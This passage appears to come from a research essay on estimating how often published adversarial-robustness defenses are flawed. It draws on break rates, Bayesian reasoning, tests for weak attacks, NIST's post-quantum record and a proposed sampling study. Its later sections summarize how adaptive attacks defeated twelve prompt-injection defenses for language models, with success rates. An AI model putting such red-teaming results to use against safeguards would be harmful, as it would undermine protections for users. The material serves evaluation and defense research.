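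A proof is the strongest evidence that a defense is robust. Croce and Hein tested a classifier for handwritten digits whose developers had proved it robust on 93.32% of the test images, for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The true robust accuracy must lie between those two figures, so only about 64 of the 10,000 test images are in doubt. The proof covers only changes within the stated limit, and even with it, the developers also published an attack-based estimate of 96.38%, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

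### How many defenses outsiders have examined

A rough count suggests that most unbroken defenses are unexamined. The main image-classifier samples from 2017 to 2020 contain 62 different defenses. The 2022 study of test-time defenses adds nine, for a total of 71 if none appeared in an earlier sample. The best available figure for the size of the literature is the 1,652 candidate papers that *AutoAdvExBench* found by automatic search.

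| | Defenses | Share of 1,652 | Not broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked individually | 41 | 2.5% | 2 |
| Tested only with AutoAttack | 30 | 1.8% | 22 |
| In any of the five samples | 71 | 4.3% | 24 |

The last column counts an AutoAttack result as a break if a paper's model lost more than 10 points. The two defenses that held up against individual attacks are adversarial training and its cascade variant. Of the 1,652 candidates, 47 were broken, which leaves 1,605 without a break in these samples. Only 24 of those, or 1.5%, were examined and survived, 22 of them against a standard suite.

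These percentages are crude because both the numerator and the denominator are unreliable. Some of the 1,652 papers the search found don't propose a defense. If only half do, the share examined rises from 4.3% to 8.6%. The search also covered papers that appeared after the last of the five samples, so those attackers could not have chosen them.

The numerator leaves out breaks of single defenses, such as those of AI-Guardian and Sabre. It also leaves out informal tests. Researchers who propose a new defense often attack a few earlier ones to show that theirs is better. These tests could be numerous, but nobody has collected the results. If they covered another 250 defenses, and half of the candidate papers were false positives, about 39% of defenses would have been examined. Most would still be unexamined, and many of the rest would have faced little more than a standard attack. Researchers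 have a reason to report a rival's weak result, but little reason to spend a week improving an attack on it.

Automated attackers could raise the share quickly, though so far the tests have been weak. The language-model agents in *AutoAdvExBench* attacked defenses from 44 papers. At least a dozen of those defenses were already in the five samples, so the agents add at most 32, which would bring the share to about 6%. In the March 2025 version, no agent broke EMPIR, the honeypot defense or "ensemble everything everywhere", although people had already broken all three, so an agent's failure to break a defense was poor evidence that the defense was sound.

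### How much a failed attack should raise confidence

The value of a failed attack depends on attack power (π), the chance of breaking a flawed defense. Let p now stand for the probability that a defense is sound before anyone attacks it (in the formula for the selection ratio, p meant something else). A sound defense always stays unbroken, while a flawed one stays unbroken with probability 1 − π. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an unbroken defense is sound:

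**P(sound | unbroken) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − π))**

The numerator is the share of all defenses that are sound. The denominator is the share that are unbroken, including flawed ones the attackers missed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defenses are sound, so p = 0.2, and attackers examine all 1,000.

| Attack power | Flawed defenses that escape, of 800 | Unbroken defenses | Probability that an unbroken one is sound |
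|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 560 | 760 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 280 | 0.71 |

An attack with zero power is equivalent to no attack, so the first row also describes unexamined defenses, provided that whether attackers ignore a defense is unrelated to whether it is sound. Surviving an attack with a power of 0.3 barely changes the probability that a defense is sound. Surviving one with a power of 0.9 makes the defense more likely sound than not, but leaves a 29% chance of an undiscovered flaw. Reaching 95% confidence that the defense is sound, from the same starting point, would require an attack power of almost 0.99.

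The formula is simpler in odds. Surviving an examination of power π multiplies the odds that a defense is sound by 1/(1 − π), which is 10 when π is 0.9 but only 1.4 when π is 0.3. The starting odds matter just as much. If half of all defenses were sound, surviving an examination of power 0.9 would bring the probability of soundness to 0.91 instead of 0.71.

Several failed attacks are better evidence that a defense is sound than one failed attack only if they would miss different flaws. Suppose two attacks each have a power of 0.7, so each breaks 70% of flawed defenses, and 20% of all defenses are sound (p = 0.2). If the attacks' misses are independent, 9% of flawed defenses escape both, and a defense that survives has a 0.74 probability of being sound. If the attacks always miss the same flaws, 30% escape and the probability is 0.45, the same as after one attack. This is a good reason to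 test defenses with different kinds of attack. On one model in Croce and Hein's survey, the gradient-free search left accuracy at 71%, while a gradient attack brought it below 1%. On k-Winners-Take-All, the gradient-free search was the most effective attack.

Attack power, π, depends on the kind of flaw as well as on the attacker's time and access to the code. The same attack can be nearly certain to expose one kind of flaw but unable to detect another, and the same expert has less power with an hour and a rebuilt copy than with a week and the original code. Nobody can determine π from a published evaluation, but researchers have found ways to detect when it is low.

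### Planting adversarial examples

The test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* runs an attack on a modified model that is certain to have adversarial examples but is otherwise as close as possible to the original. In a typical image classifier, many layers turn the image into a list of features, and a last layer turns the features into class scores. The testers keep the feature layers and replace the last one. They generate two groups of randomly altered copies of a test image, one well inside the permitted limit and one exactly on it, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart perfectly. The original image belongs to the first group, so every copy in the second is an adversarial example, a permitted alteration that changes the model's answer.

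The testers run the defense's original attack on this model, then repeat the procedure for other images. The score is the share of images for which the attack succeeds, and an attack passes if it scores at least 95%. As a control, the testers also try random alterations, about as many as the attack tries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. The testers recommend starting with a very hard version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, and an attack that never reaches that point fails the test.

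Detectors need a second version of the test, because an attack could succeed while ignoring the detector. In the first version, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector misses, and in the second, one that the detector catches. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

The testers applied this test to thirteen peer-reviewed defenses, eleven of which already had published breaks. The original attacks on eleven of the thirteen failed the test. The attack on the method by Sarkar and colleagues found a planted example only 4% of the time, so the testers looked at the code. Some of the network's layers kept updating during the attack, so the model under attack behaved differently from the one its developers meant to test. Freezing those layers and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 100%, and the repaired attack also broke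 the defense. The original attack on the two versions of the detector-based defense by Yang and colleagues scored 26% and 63% because it ignored the detector. A new attack that also targeted the detector scored 99%.

Scores also seem to depend on attack strength. Three attacks on the same defense left it with robust accuracies of 32%, 8% and 0.7%. As the testers made the planted examples harder to find, the two weaker attacks failed more often, while the strongest still found them every time.

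Two flawed evaluations still passed the test. EMPIR's evaluation used a competent attack but aimed it at the wrong label. The attack pushed each image away from the label the model had predicted instead of the correct one, so when the model had already misclassified an image, the attack could accidentally correct the mistake. The test can't catch this error because the modified model classifies every image correctly before the attack. In the other case, the test was too easy because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

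The test also erred in the opposite direction, failing four of the thirteen improved attacks even though they had broken their defenses. A failed test therefore shows that an attack could be better, which matters a great deal if the attack found nothing but hardly at all if it succeeded. The sample also contains no sound defenses, so it can't show how often a good attack on one would fail the test.

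The test also has a narrower scope than the formula, since classifiers without a simple last layer need their own version. The test's score is the share of images on which an attack finds planted examples, whereas π is the share of flawed defenses that an examination breaks. Planted examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A score of 95% therefore doesn't mean that π is 0.95, but a score of 4% is a good reason to treat π as close to zero.

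### Six signs of a failing attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, looked for signs of failure in the attack itself. A gradient attack proceeds in small steps, and most of the known ways it can fail leave traces in those steps.

| Sign | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Approximate the step that blocks it |
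| Unstable error | The error changes by 10% or more on average among 100 nearly identical images | Average over many slightly altered copies |
| Silent success | The path contains an adversarial example but the attack returns a later, harmless image | Keep the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The error is still changing by at least 1% of its range in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
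| Wrong target | The altered image fools a simplified copy but not the real defense | Attack the whole defense |
| Failure without limits | The attack fails even when it may change the image as much as it likes | Give the attack a different goal |

Pintor and colleagues found silent success, an ordinary programming mistake, in the standard gradient attack of four widely used software libraries. Researchers who used the affected versions in the usual way may have overestimated a defense's robustness.

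Pintor and colleagues tested the signs on seven defenses, using 100 images for each. Others had already shown flaws in six of them, but nobody had previously broken the seventh, a detector called Deep Neural Rejection. All seven original attacks showed at least one sign, while competent attacks on an undefended model and an adversarially trained one showed none. The table gives robust accuracy under the original attack, under the better of AutoAttack's two gradient methods, and after the remedies.

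| Defense | Original attack | Better automatic attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one part) | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression, with a layer that distorts gradients | 74% | 51% | 1% |
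| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |

These results also allow a rough estimate of the power of standard attacks. If a break means losing at least half of the originally measured accuracy, the two automatic attacks broke four and five of the seven defenses separately, and six together. An attack power of 6/7 would raise the probability of soundness from 0.2 to 0.64. But 6/7 is probably too high, because the sample includes only defenses with flaws that somebody found. Standard attacks would presumably miss more of the flaws that nobody has found.

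The signs can also appear when a defense has no known flaw. Pintor and colleagues ran the two automatic attacks on six more models, several of them refinements of adversarial training, and all six showed failure without limits on at least two of ten images. They concluded that the evaluations were unreliable. One of the six, which improves adversarial training with extra unlabeled images, lost only three points in Croce and Hein's survey, from 62.5% to 59.5%. It may have a hidden weakness, but it isn't broken until an attack exposes one. The absence of signs is also only weak evidence that an evaluation is reliable, since Pintor and colleagues can detect only the failures they know about. They also chose their two numerical thresholds using the same models on which they report results, although the gap between good and bad cases was wide for the sign of unstable error.

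Both methods can rule out a published evaluation as evidence when its attack was obviously too weak, without anyone having to break the defense first. Neither method proves that an unbroken defense is robust.

### The record of adversarial training

Few uncertified defenses have faced as much attack as the one Madry and colleagues proposed. For each batch of training images, a gradient attack searches within the permitted limit for the changes that most increase the model's error. The developers then adjust the model's weights to reduce the error on those altered images. In symbols, they choose the weights θ that minimize the average over the training images of

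max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ no larger than ε

where x is an image, y its correct label, L the error and ε the limit. The maximum stands for an ideal attacker. The real attack used in training only approximates it, which is why the method comes without a proof. Unlike many defenses that later broke, it does nothing to hide the gradient.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured the original model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 47%. Two years later, Croce and Hein measured 44.04% under AutoAttack, compared with a published figure of 47.04%. Their result appears to be the latest independent measurement of that model. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 88.50% under AutoAttack, down from 89.62%.

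AutoAttack succeeded on about 300 of the 4,704 images the defense had seemed to protect. A small drop is unsurprising, because the published figure was only an upper bound. The lower score corrects that figure but doesn't refute the important claim, which was that training on adversarial examples gives a model substantial robustness that an undefended model lacks. An undefended model's accuracy falls to zero under the same attacks. To refute the claim, an attack would have to bring the defended model's accuracy close to zero, or at least far below 44%.

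The individual attacks also agree closely. AutoAttack's three gradient-based methods left this model with 44.3%, 44.8% and 44.8% accuracy, and combining all four attacks lowered the figure only to 44.0%. On k-Winners-Take-All, by contrast, the four attacks' results ranged from 20% to 79%. A hidden obstacle would probably affect different attacks differently, so close agreement suggests that little remains to be found, though all the attacks could be missing the same weakness.

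Published claims to outperform adversarial training have held up less well than adversarial training itself. In Croce and Hein's main comparison of 25 CIFAR-10 models, adversarial training had a published accuracy of 47.04% and scored 44.04% under AutoAttack. Seven of the models had higher published accuracies but scored lower under AutoAttack, the most extreme falling from 66.9% to 26.9%. The models that did improve on adversarial training were mostly variations of it, often trained on more data. In 2022, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* still described adversarial training and its variants as the only general-purpose defenses that nobody had circumvented.

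Adversarial training has survived attack because its developers claimed modest protection and attackers found roughly that amount, but it has not solved the problem. The model still misclassifies more than half of the images under a change too small for most people to notice. It also labels only 87% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 95% for a standard model on RobustBench.

### What a leaderboard of survivors leaves out

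A reader who looks up the best defenses will probably find this family and little else. RobustBench, which a group including Croce and Hein started in 2020, requires models to have usable gradients, give the same answer each time they see the same image, and classify without running an optimization. The maintainers reason that defenses which violate these conditions often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, though they recognize an exception for methods with concrete proofs. RobustBench also includes models with verified robustness, but its maintainers refer readers mainly interested in proofs to other work.

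These conditions make the scores more trustworthy, because AutoAttack works best on models that meet them. They also exclude many of the defenses that fail. They would rule out the three randomized defenses in Croce and Hein's survey, two of which had lost more than 10 points. They would also rule out any test-time defense that optimizes its input before classifying it, a type that did badly in the 2022 study.

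Suppose a field has produced 100 defenses. Half meet the leaderboard's conditions, and 10 of those are flawed. The other half don't, and 45 of those are flawed. So 55% of all the defenses are flawed, but only 20% of the eligible ones are. If the developers of half of the flawed eligible defenses decide not to submit them, the leaderboard contains 5 flawed entries out of 45, or 11%. The maintainers have done nothing wrong, and every score may be correct, but the share of flawed defenses on the leaderboard is a fifth of the share in the field.

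The leaderboard also leaves out the evidence of overstatement. It ranks models by measured accuracy, and the copy in Carlini's test question has no column for what the developers originally claimed. The model that fell from 66.9% to 26.9% would be listed at 26.9%, with no sign of the higher claim. That suits someone choosing a model to use, but it makes the list useless for estimating how often published claims are false.

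Success on a fixed test can also become less informative over time, because developers learn what scores well on it. RobustBench's maintainers recognize that new defenses may become fitted to AutoAttack, and they invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy any accepted attack has produced and flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. According to Pintor and colleagues, RobustBench flags a model when AutoAttack's gradient-free search does better than its gradient attacks. This check catches some disrupted gradients, but it misses flaws that make all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail.

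It is unclear how current the leaderboard is in 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of robustbench*, a page that tracks the project's software, dates version 1.1 to more than three years ago. Version 1.0, about a year older, already covered more than 120 evaluations and 80 models. The project may still be active, since the maintainers can add entries without a new release. In the copy of the CIFAR-10 ranking from 2024 or later, the best 2024 entry had 69.71%, below the 71.07% from 2023. Progress on this measure had apparently slowed by then, but neither figure is necessarily the record for 2026.

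## What a break rate can and cannot justify

A count of broken defenses can bound the failure rate, but how tightly depends on assumptions about chance, selection and the attackers' skill. Neither the count nor a leaderboard of surviving defenses measures the failure rate directly.

### What chance alone allows

If the nine defenses in the 2018 sample had been drawn at random from a large literature, the seven breaks would give an exact 95% interval of about 40% to 97% for the failure rate. Rates in that range fit the result reasonably well. At a failure rate of 40%, attackers would break seven or more of nine defenses only 2.5% of the time (exactly seven 2.1% of the time, and eight or nine another 0.4%). At 97%, they would break seven or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

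When every defense in the sample breaks, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the break rate is 100%. For thirteen breaks out of thirteen, the lower end is the rate F at which F¹³ = 0.025, or about 75%.

| Result | Break rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 detectors (2017) | 100% | 69–100% |
| 7 of 9 ICLR defenses (2018) | 78% | 40–97% |
| 13 of 13 conference defenses (2020) | 100% | 75–100% |
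| 13 of 49 models down by more than 10 points (2020) | 27% | 15–41% |
| 12 of 12 language-model defenses (2025) | 100% | 74–100% |

These intervals account only for random sampling error. The calculation assumes that every defense in the population had the same chance of entering the sample, independently of the others, so it doesn't correct for a preference for weak targets. A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't remove this bias. If half of the defenses in a literature are flawed and flawed defenses are three times as likely to be examined, attackers will break about 75% of the defenses they examine. With 900 defenses in the sample, the interval would run from about 72% to 78%, which excludes the true rate of 50%.

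Athalye and colleagues attacked every paper at the 2018 conference that met their criteria, so the break rate for those papers has no sampling error. The 40–97% interval matters only to readers who treat those nine papers as a sample of a larger group, such as all uncertified defenses of that period.

### Bounds that assume nothing about unexamined defenses

Another approach is to bound the failure rate without assuming anything about the unexamined defenses. Suppose a list of N defenses contains b broken ones, s that held up and u unexamined ones. The failure rate is b/N if all the unexamined defenses are sound and (b + u)/N if all of them are flawed. These bounds differ by u/N, the unexamined share of the list.

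The twelve relevant ICLR 2018 papers give fairly tight bounds on the share of defenses that are flawed. Seven defenses were broken, two held up, and the attackers left three out, so the share is between 7/12 (58%) and 10/12 (83%). Two of the three omitted defenses have proofs, and anyone who accepts them can lower the upper bound to 8/12 (67%).

These figures assume the attackers' verdicts are correct. If the partly circumvented defense doesn't count as broken, the lower bound falls to 50%. If the two that held up might have undiscovered flaws, the upper bound rises to 100%, or to 83% if the proofs are accepted.

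The same method is almost useless for the whole literature. *AutoAdvExBench* counts about thirty published breaks and 1,652 candidate papers, which puts the failure rate between about 2% and 100%. With the 47 breaks and 24 survivors from the five image samples instead, the range is about 3–99%. Removing papers that don't really propose a defense would raise the lower bound by a few points at most.

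Narrowing the range to 20 percentage points would require examining 80% of the list, or about 1,320 papers. A random sample needs far fewer, because randomness justifies treating the unexamined defenses as similar to the examined ones.

### Correcting for selection and missed flaws

We can correct a break rate without a random sample if we are willing to guess the selection ratio. Seven broken defenses out of nine correspond to odds of 3.5. If flawed defenses were three times as likely as sound ones to enter the sample, the odds in the population are 3.5/3, and the failure rate is 54%. If they were a third as likely, the odds are 10.5 and the rate is 91%. The failure rate is below one half only if the ratio exceeds 3.5.

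Within ICLR 2018, the ratio is close to one because the attackers included every eligible paper. A guess of 3 or 1/3 is a guess about how the papers accepted there differ from the rest of the literature.

Attackers also miss flaws. If they break a flawed defense with probability π, the break rate B is only π times the share of flawed defenses in the sample. Dividing B by π recovers that share, and the selection ratio r then converts it into a failure rate for the population:

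**odds(failure rate) = B / (r × (π − B))**

This assumes that attackers also report the defenses they fail to break. The table applies it to seven of nine.

| Selection ratio | Every flaw found | 90% found | 80% found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 | 78% | 86% | 97% |
| 3 | 54% | 68% | 92% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 78% |

Correcting for imperfect attacks always raises the estimated break rate. The correction can add little for the 2018 sample, because only two defenses were unbroken and one of them is the version of adversarial training that attackers have still not circumvented. It could matter much more for the 27% in Croce and Hein's survey. If their fixed attacks exposed only half of the models whose robust accuracy a tailored attack would lower by more than 10 points, the true share would be 53%.

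Evidence from language models suggests that power well below 1 is realistic even for attacks designed against a particular defense. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested eight defenses with three attacks each. In eight of the 24 cases, the adaptive attack, whose malicious instructions were optimized against the defended model, did worse than the non-adaptive version, optimized against the undefended model.

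Selection bias adds to the uncertainty from chance. If flawed defenses could have been anywhere from one-third to three times as likely to be chosen as sound ones, the 40–97% interval widens to 18–99%. The thirteen-of-thirteen result is more robust. Its lower end falls from 75% to 50% if flawed defenses were three times as likely to be chosen, and they would have to be about twelve times as likely for a failure rate of 20% to fit the result. Tramèr and his coauthors had doubts about some of their targets, but nothing in their account suggests a preference that strong.

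### A field with a known denominator

Cryptography offers a rare case in which the full list of candidates is public and outsiders have spent years attacking them. In 2017, NIST posted 69 complete submissions to a competition for encryption and signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, checked which had been broken by November 2023. He chose this pool partly for its prominence, which left him little freedom to pick cases that would produce an interesting result.

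| Group | Submissions | Broken | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those, chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those, not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Bernstein calls these "currently-known-failure rates" and warns that the actual rates could be much higher. He counts a scheme as broken only if breaking the smallest version its designers proposed is known to take less work than breaking AES-128, a standard cipher, by trying every key. He counts unclear cases, such as Kyber, as unbroken. Kyber's designers estimated that an attack on the latest version of their smallest scheme would take between 2¹³⁵ and 2¹⁶⁵ elementary operations, a range that includes the threshold of 2¹⁴³.

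Known failures may undercount actual failures, just as published breaks may undercount flawed defenses. But because the total number of submissions is known, the known failures give a much more informative lower bound. At least 48% of the submissions failed, whereas the lower bound for adversarial defenses is about 2%. The upper bound is still 100%, since a scheme with no known attack may still be insecure.

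The second row of the table shows how misleading survival can be. In January 2019, when NIST announced its choices for round 2, the 48 remaining schemes had a known failure rate of zero by definition. Less than five years later, a quarter of them had been broken. NIST moved one of them, SIKE, into round 4 a few weeks before two teams published fast attacks on it.

The schemes NIST chose also did worse than the ones it passed over. Bernstein suggests that the agency may have favored fast schemes, which may be less secure. Alternatively, being chosen may have attracted attackers. In the extreme case, NIST chose the more secure schemes, and the others only look better because fewer people have attacked them. If later attacks broke six more of the 20 schemes NIST passed over and none of the chosen ones, the failure rate for all 48 would be 37.5%, slightly above the chosen group's 36%. Prominent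 adversarial defenses raise the same problem, and no one in either field has measured attackers' attention well enough to solve it.

The difference between the two groups may also be partly luck. Bernstein calculates a probability below 1% that a random choice would do so badly, but his figure also includes the chance that so few schemes would break in total. Given that twelve of the 48 schemes broke, a random choice of 28 would include ten or more of the broken ones about 4% of the time. Bernstein acknowledges that four of the ten rest on related mathematics and were broken together. Counting those four as one scheme raises the probability to about 13%.

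Adversarial defenses often share weaknesses. The seven defenses defeated by the 2018 attacks relied on three ways of disrupting the gradient, so their failures are not seven independent pieces of evidence about new defense ideas in general.

The 48% rate shouldn't be applied to adversarial defenses. NIST set one minimum security level for every submission, whereas a defense counts as broken relative to what its developers claimed. Anyone who entered the competition was inviting attack, and cryptographers could build a reputation by breaking a single entry, while breaking a single defense brings little credit in machine learning. The rate also depends on the threshold for a break as much as it did for image defenses. About 20 of the 33 breaks are attacks that were carried out, and the others rest on estimates of the computation an attack would need. Counting only the attacks carried out would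 lower the rate to 29%.

### Four uses of a break rate

A break rate can reasonably serve as a starting probability that a new defense of the same kind is flawed. For example, a leading conference might have just accepted an uncertified defense for image classifiers that is built on a new idea and claims white-box robustness. The thirteen defenses of 2020 fit that description closely, and even with a selection ratio of 3, at least half of such defenses would be flawed. A reader therefore has fairly good grounds for starting from a probability of 50% or more. The developers' own adaptive attack isn't a good reason to start lower, because nearly all of the thirteen had been tested that way.

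A break rate gives a good starting probability only when the defenses in the sample resemble the one being judged. For a new refinement of adversarial training, Croce and Hein's survey is the better guide, and it suggests that the defense's robustness will be modestly overstated rather than collapse. Failure rates can differ just as much among defenses against the same attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defense that relied on the model itself eventually leaked the information it was meant to protect, while filtering the model's output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. Pooling these results into one break rate would give a poor starting probability for either kind of defense.

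Bernstein notes that extrapolating from past failures can steer people away from secure systems as well as insecure ones. He suggests testing a method of extrapolation by applying it to a list of candidates and counting failures several years later. Nobody seems to have done this for adversarial defenses. Meanwhile, authors can limit their claims to what they examined. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) reviews 22 studies that came with public code or data, and states that its findings about evaluation practice apply to those studies and are not estimates for the whole field.

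A break rate is most useful as a reason to demand an outside attack before trusting a claim, because this use doesn't require an accurate rate. Suppose a fraction F of defenses are flawed, relying on a flawed one would cost L, and an outside examination costs c and finds an existing flaw with probability π. The examination is worth paying for if F × π × L is greater than c. If π is 0.7, L must be more than about 1.6 times c when F is 90%, and more than about seven times c when F is 20%. An experienced attacker can often break a defense in a few hours, so both conditions are easy to meet for any defense that protects something valuable.

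The same reasoning supports keeping a fallback. In the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), Bernstein argues that the record of broken schemes is a reason to add the new encryption to the older kind rather than replace the older kind. His argument doesn't depend on knowing the exact failure rate. He is a party to that dispute, and was calling for people to oppose a standard that would permit the new encryption alone. He also objects to defending a scheme by saying that no known attack meets a list of conditions, when each condition excludes a known attack. Developers who call a defense unbroken can make the same mistake by leaving out attacks that worked on earlier versions or in slightly different settings.

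Break rates based only on outside attacks miss some flawed claims. *0%, 45%, or 99%* describes a guardrail (a filter around a language model) whose measured benefit depended on what text it could read while being scored. With the same attack, prompts and judge, the benefit was statistically significant in three of four cases or in none, depending on the text in one internal slot. A stronger attack would not have revealed this dependence.

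Using a break rate as a verdict on one paper is much harder to defend. A reader who dismissed all nine ICLR 2018 defenses would have been right about seven but would also have wrongly dismissed adversarial training. The paper's own evidence should count for more than the break rate of similar defenses: whether its attack shows signs of failure, whether its claim is modest, and whether anyone can run the code. A reviewer can use the break rate to decide how carefully to check these things, but shouldn't treat it as a finding about the paper.

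Even when a defense fails a new test, the paper that proposed it may not have been wrong. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several language-model defenses with an attack that targets exactly what each one measures. It says this test is harder than any the defenses originally faced, and that its results are "not a correction of the original papers". If the developers claimed only to stop the attacks available at the time, a later attack can show that the defense is inadequate without showing that the claim was false. Treating the break rate as a judgment on the original papers would also worsen the imbalance between the standards for defenses and for attacks that *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* describes.

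A break rate also cannot prove that an approach cannot work. Even if the thirteen defenses were a random sample, the failure of all thirteen would be compatible with a quarter of such defenses being sound. Tramèr and colleagues never claimed that the techniques were worthless.

Adversarial training is the best evidence that a high break rate doesn't rule out a whole approach. Early versions trained on weak or precomputed adversarial examples and quickly failed under better attacks. Someone who counted those failures might have concluded that training on adversarial examples was hopeless. The version that has lasted differs mainly in running a strong attack inside the training loop.

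Ruling out an approach requires an argument about how it works. If a defense works only by hiding the gradient, and attackers have a general way to approximate hidden gradients, there is good reason to expect the next defense of that type to fail. This argument would be nearly as strong after two broken defenses as after seven.

### Whether image results carry over to language models

The samples of language-model defenses had break rates of 100%, much like the image samples of 2017 and 2020. But the tests differ. An attacker on a language model usually faces no equivalent of the pixel limit, and someone has to judge whether the answer was harmful or whether the model carried out the attacker's task.

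Automated attacks are probably weaker against language models than against image classifiers. Gradient attacks work very well on images, but text consists of separate words that can't be changed by tiny amounts. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the tests, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. A language-model defense that survives an automated attack has therefore passed an easier test than an image classifier that survives AutoAttack.

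A break rate also depends on how long the attack runs. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the strongest defenses that relied on the model lasted 247 to 277 rounds before failing. An attacker who stopped after 200 rounds would have counted them as survivors.

Judging errors, by contrast, can inflate a break rate. Evaluators usually count an attack as successful if a judge, often another language model, flags any of its outputs as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that when an attack generates many outputs, one flagged output is very weak evidence of a real break. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 63% of the time. Correcting for such errors considerably lowered the measured success of several attacks. This problem barely arises in image studies, because the correct label is known.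 Nasr and colleagues checked all of their attacks by hand, so judging errors probably don't explain their result.

Their sample of twelve also leaves out an important type of defense.

| Type | Defenses | Success of the best reported attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% or more for all three |
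| A separate filter model | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The twelve breaks shouldn't be used to predict how well defenses like CaMeL and Progent will hold up. Those defenses protect tool-using agents mainly by limiting what the surrounding system allows a model to do, whereas all twelve broken defenses depend on a model to recognize or resist the attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for attacking the newer type with full knowledge of its rules. It argues that a near-zero success rate for a strong attack would show real progress over the earlier defenses, and that a collapse would mean the field was repeating its mistake. As of June 2026, it considered both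 outcomes possible.

The unreliability of weak tests does carry over from image defenses to language-model defenses. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time when drawn from a fixed set and 96% of the time when found by an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive testing of language-model defenses worse than it was for image defenses a decade earlier. A high failure rate is therefore plausible for defenses tested only on fixed attacks, but the estimate should come from samples of language-model defenses. Adversarial training, the image defense with the best record, offers little reassurance here because it doesn't transfer well from one threat model to another, as Zhang and colleagues note.

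### A study that could measure the failure rate

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have attacked a random sample of adversarial defenses, though researchers in nearby fields have used most of the methods such a study would need.

The organizers would first publish a list of every defense in a stated population, such as all uncertified image defenses posted between 2020 and 2025. The 1,652 candidates found by *AutoAdvExBench* would be a good start, after someone removes the papers that don't propose a defense. The organizers would then draw a random sample from the list. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) sampled 101 papers, or roughly 6.4%, from a list of about the same size, but its auditors only had to read the papers, which is much less work than attacking a defense.

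The draw should be stratified, which means dividing the list into groups and sampling each one separately. Venue and code release are the obvious choices for grouping because both could be related to failure. In the 2018 sample, three of the four defenses with complete public code broke, as did four of the five without it, but nine defenses are far too few to show whether code makes a difference.

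Without stratification, a sample could contain very few defenses with public code or other material. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviewed 231 original experiments on defenses that use generative models, and only 17 (7%) came with any. A simple random sample of 50 from such a literature would contain about four with public material.

*From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) comes closest to this design. It checks the published code of systems that use language models to confirm software vulnerabilities. The study listed 104 papers, found reachable material for 59, and used a published seed to draw a random sample of 18 from those, stratified by year. It fixed the sample before running anything. Because the sample came only from those 59 papers, the results can't be extended to the other 45. A sample of defenses must include some without code, which the attackers would have to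 rebuild.

Every defense should then face the same amount of work, for example one week from each of two experienced attackers. Each should also count as broken at the same threshold, such as losing half of its claimed robust accuracy. The attackers should run standard attacks as well as their own, because adaptive attacks did worse in a third of the Gemini tests. They should also use the settings in which the developers made their claim. *SoK* (2025), a review of defenses against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model during training), ran defenses from their official code and found that results varied considerably with the dataset.

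To measure attack power, the organizers could secretly add some defenses with flaws that only they know about. They would announce the sample in advance and publish every outcome, including failed attacks and defenses nobody could rebuild. If three of the 50 can't be rebuilt, the study should report the failure rate with all three counted as sound and again with all three counted as flawed, which adds six percentage points of uncertainty.

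A simple random sample of 50 defenses would give a useful estimate of the overall break rate. If 35 broke, the exact 95% confidence interval would be 55–82%. If 45 broke, it would be 78–97%, and if all 50 did, 93–100%. Halving the width of these intervals would take about four times as many defenses.

A stratified sample needs weights. In this invented example, 60% of papers in the literature neither appeared at a leading venue nor have public code, but such papers make up only 40% of the sample.

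| Group | Share of literature | Examined | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading venue, code | 10% | 10 | 6 |
| Leading venue, no code | 10% | 10 | 7 |
| Other venue, code | 20% | 10 | 8 |
| Other venue, no code | 60% | 20 | 18 |

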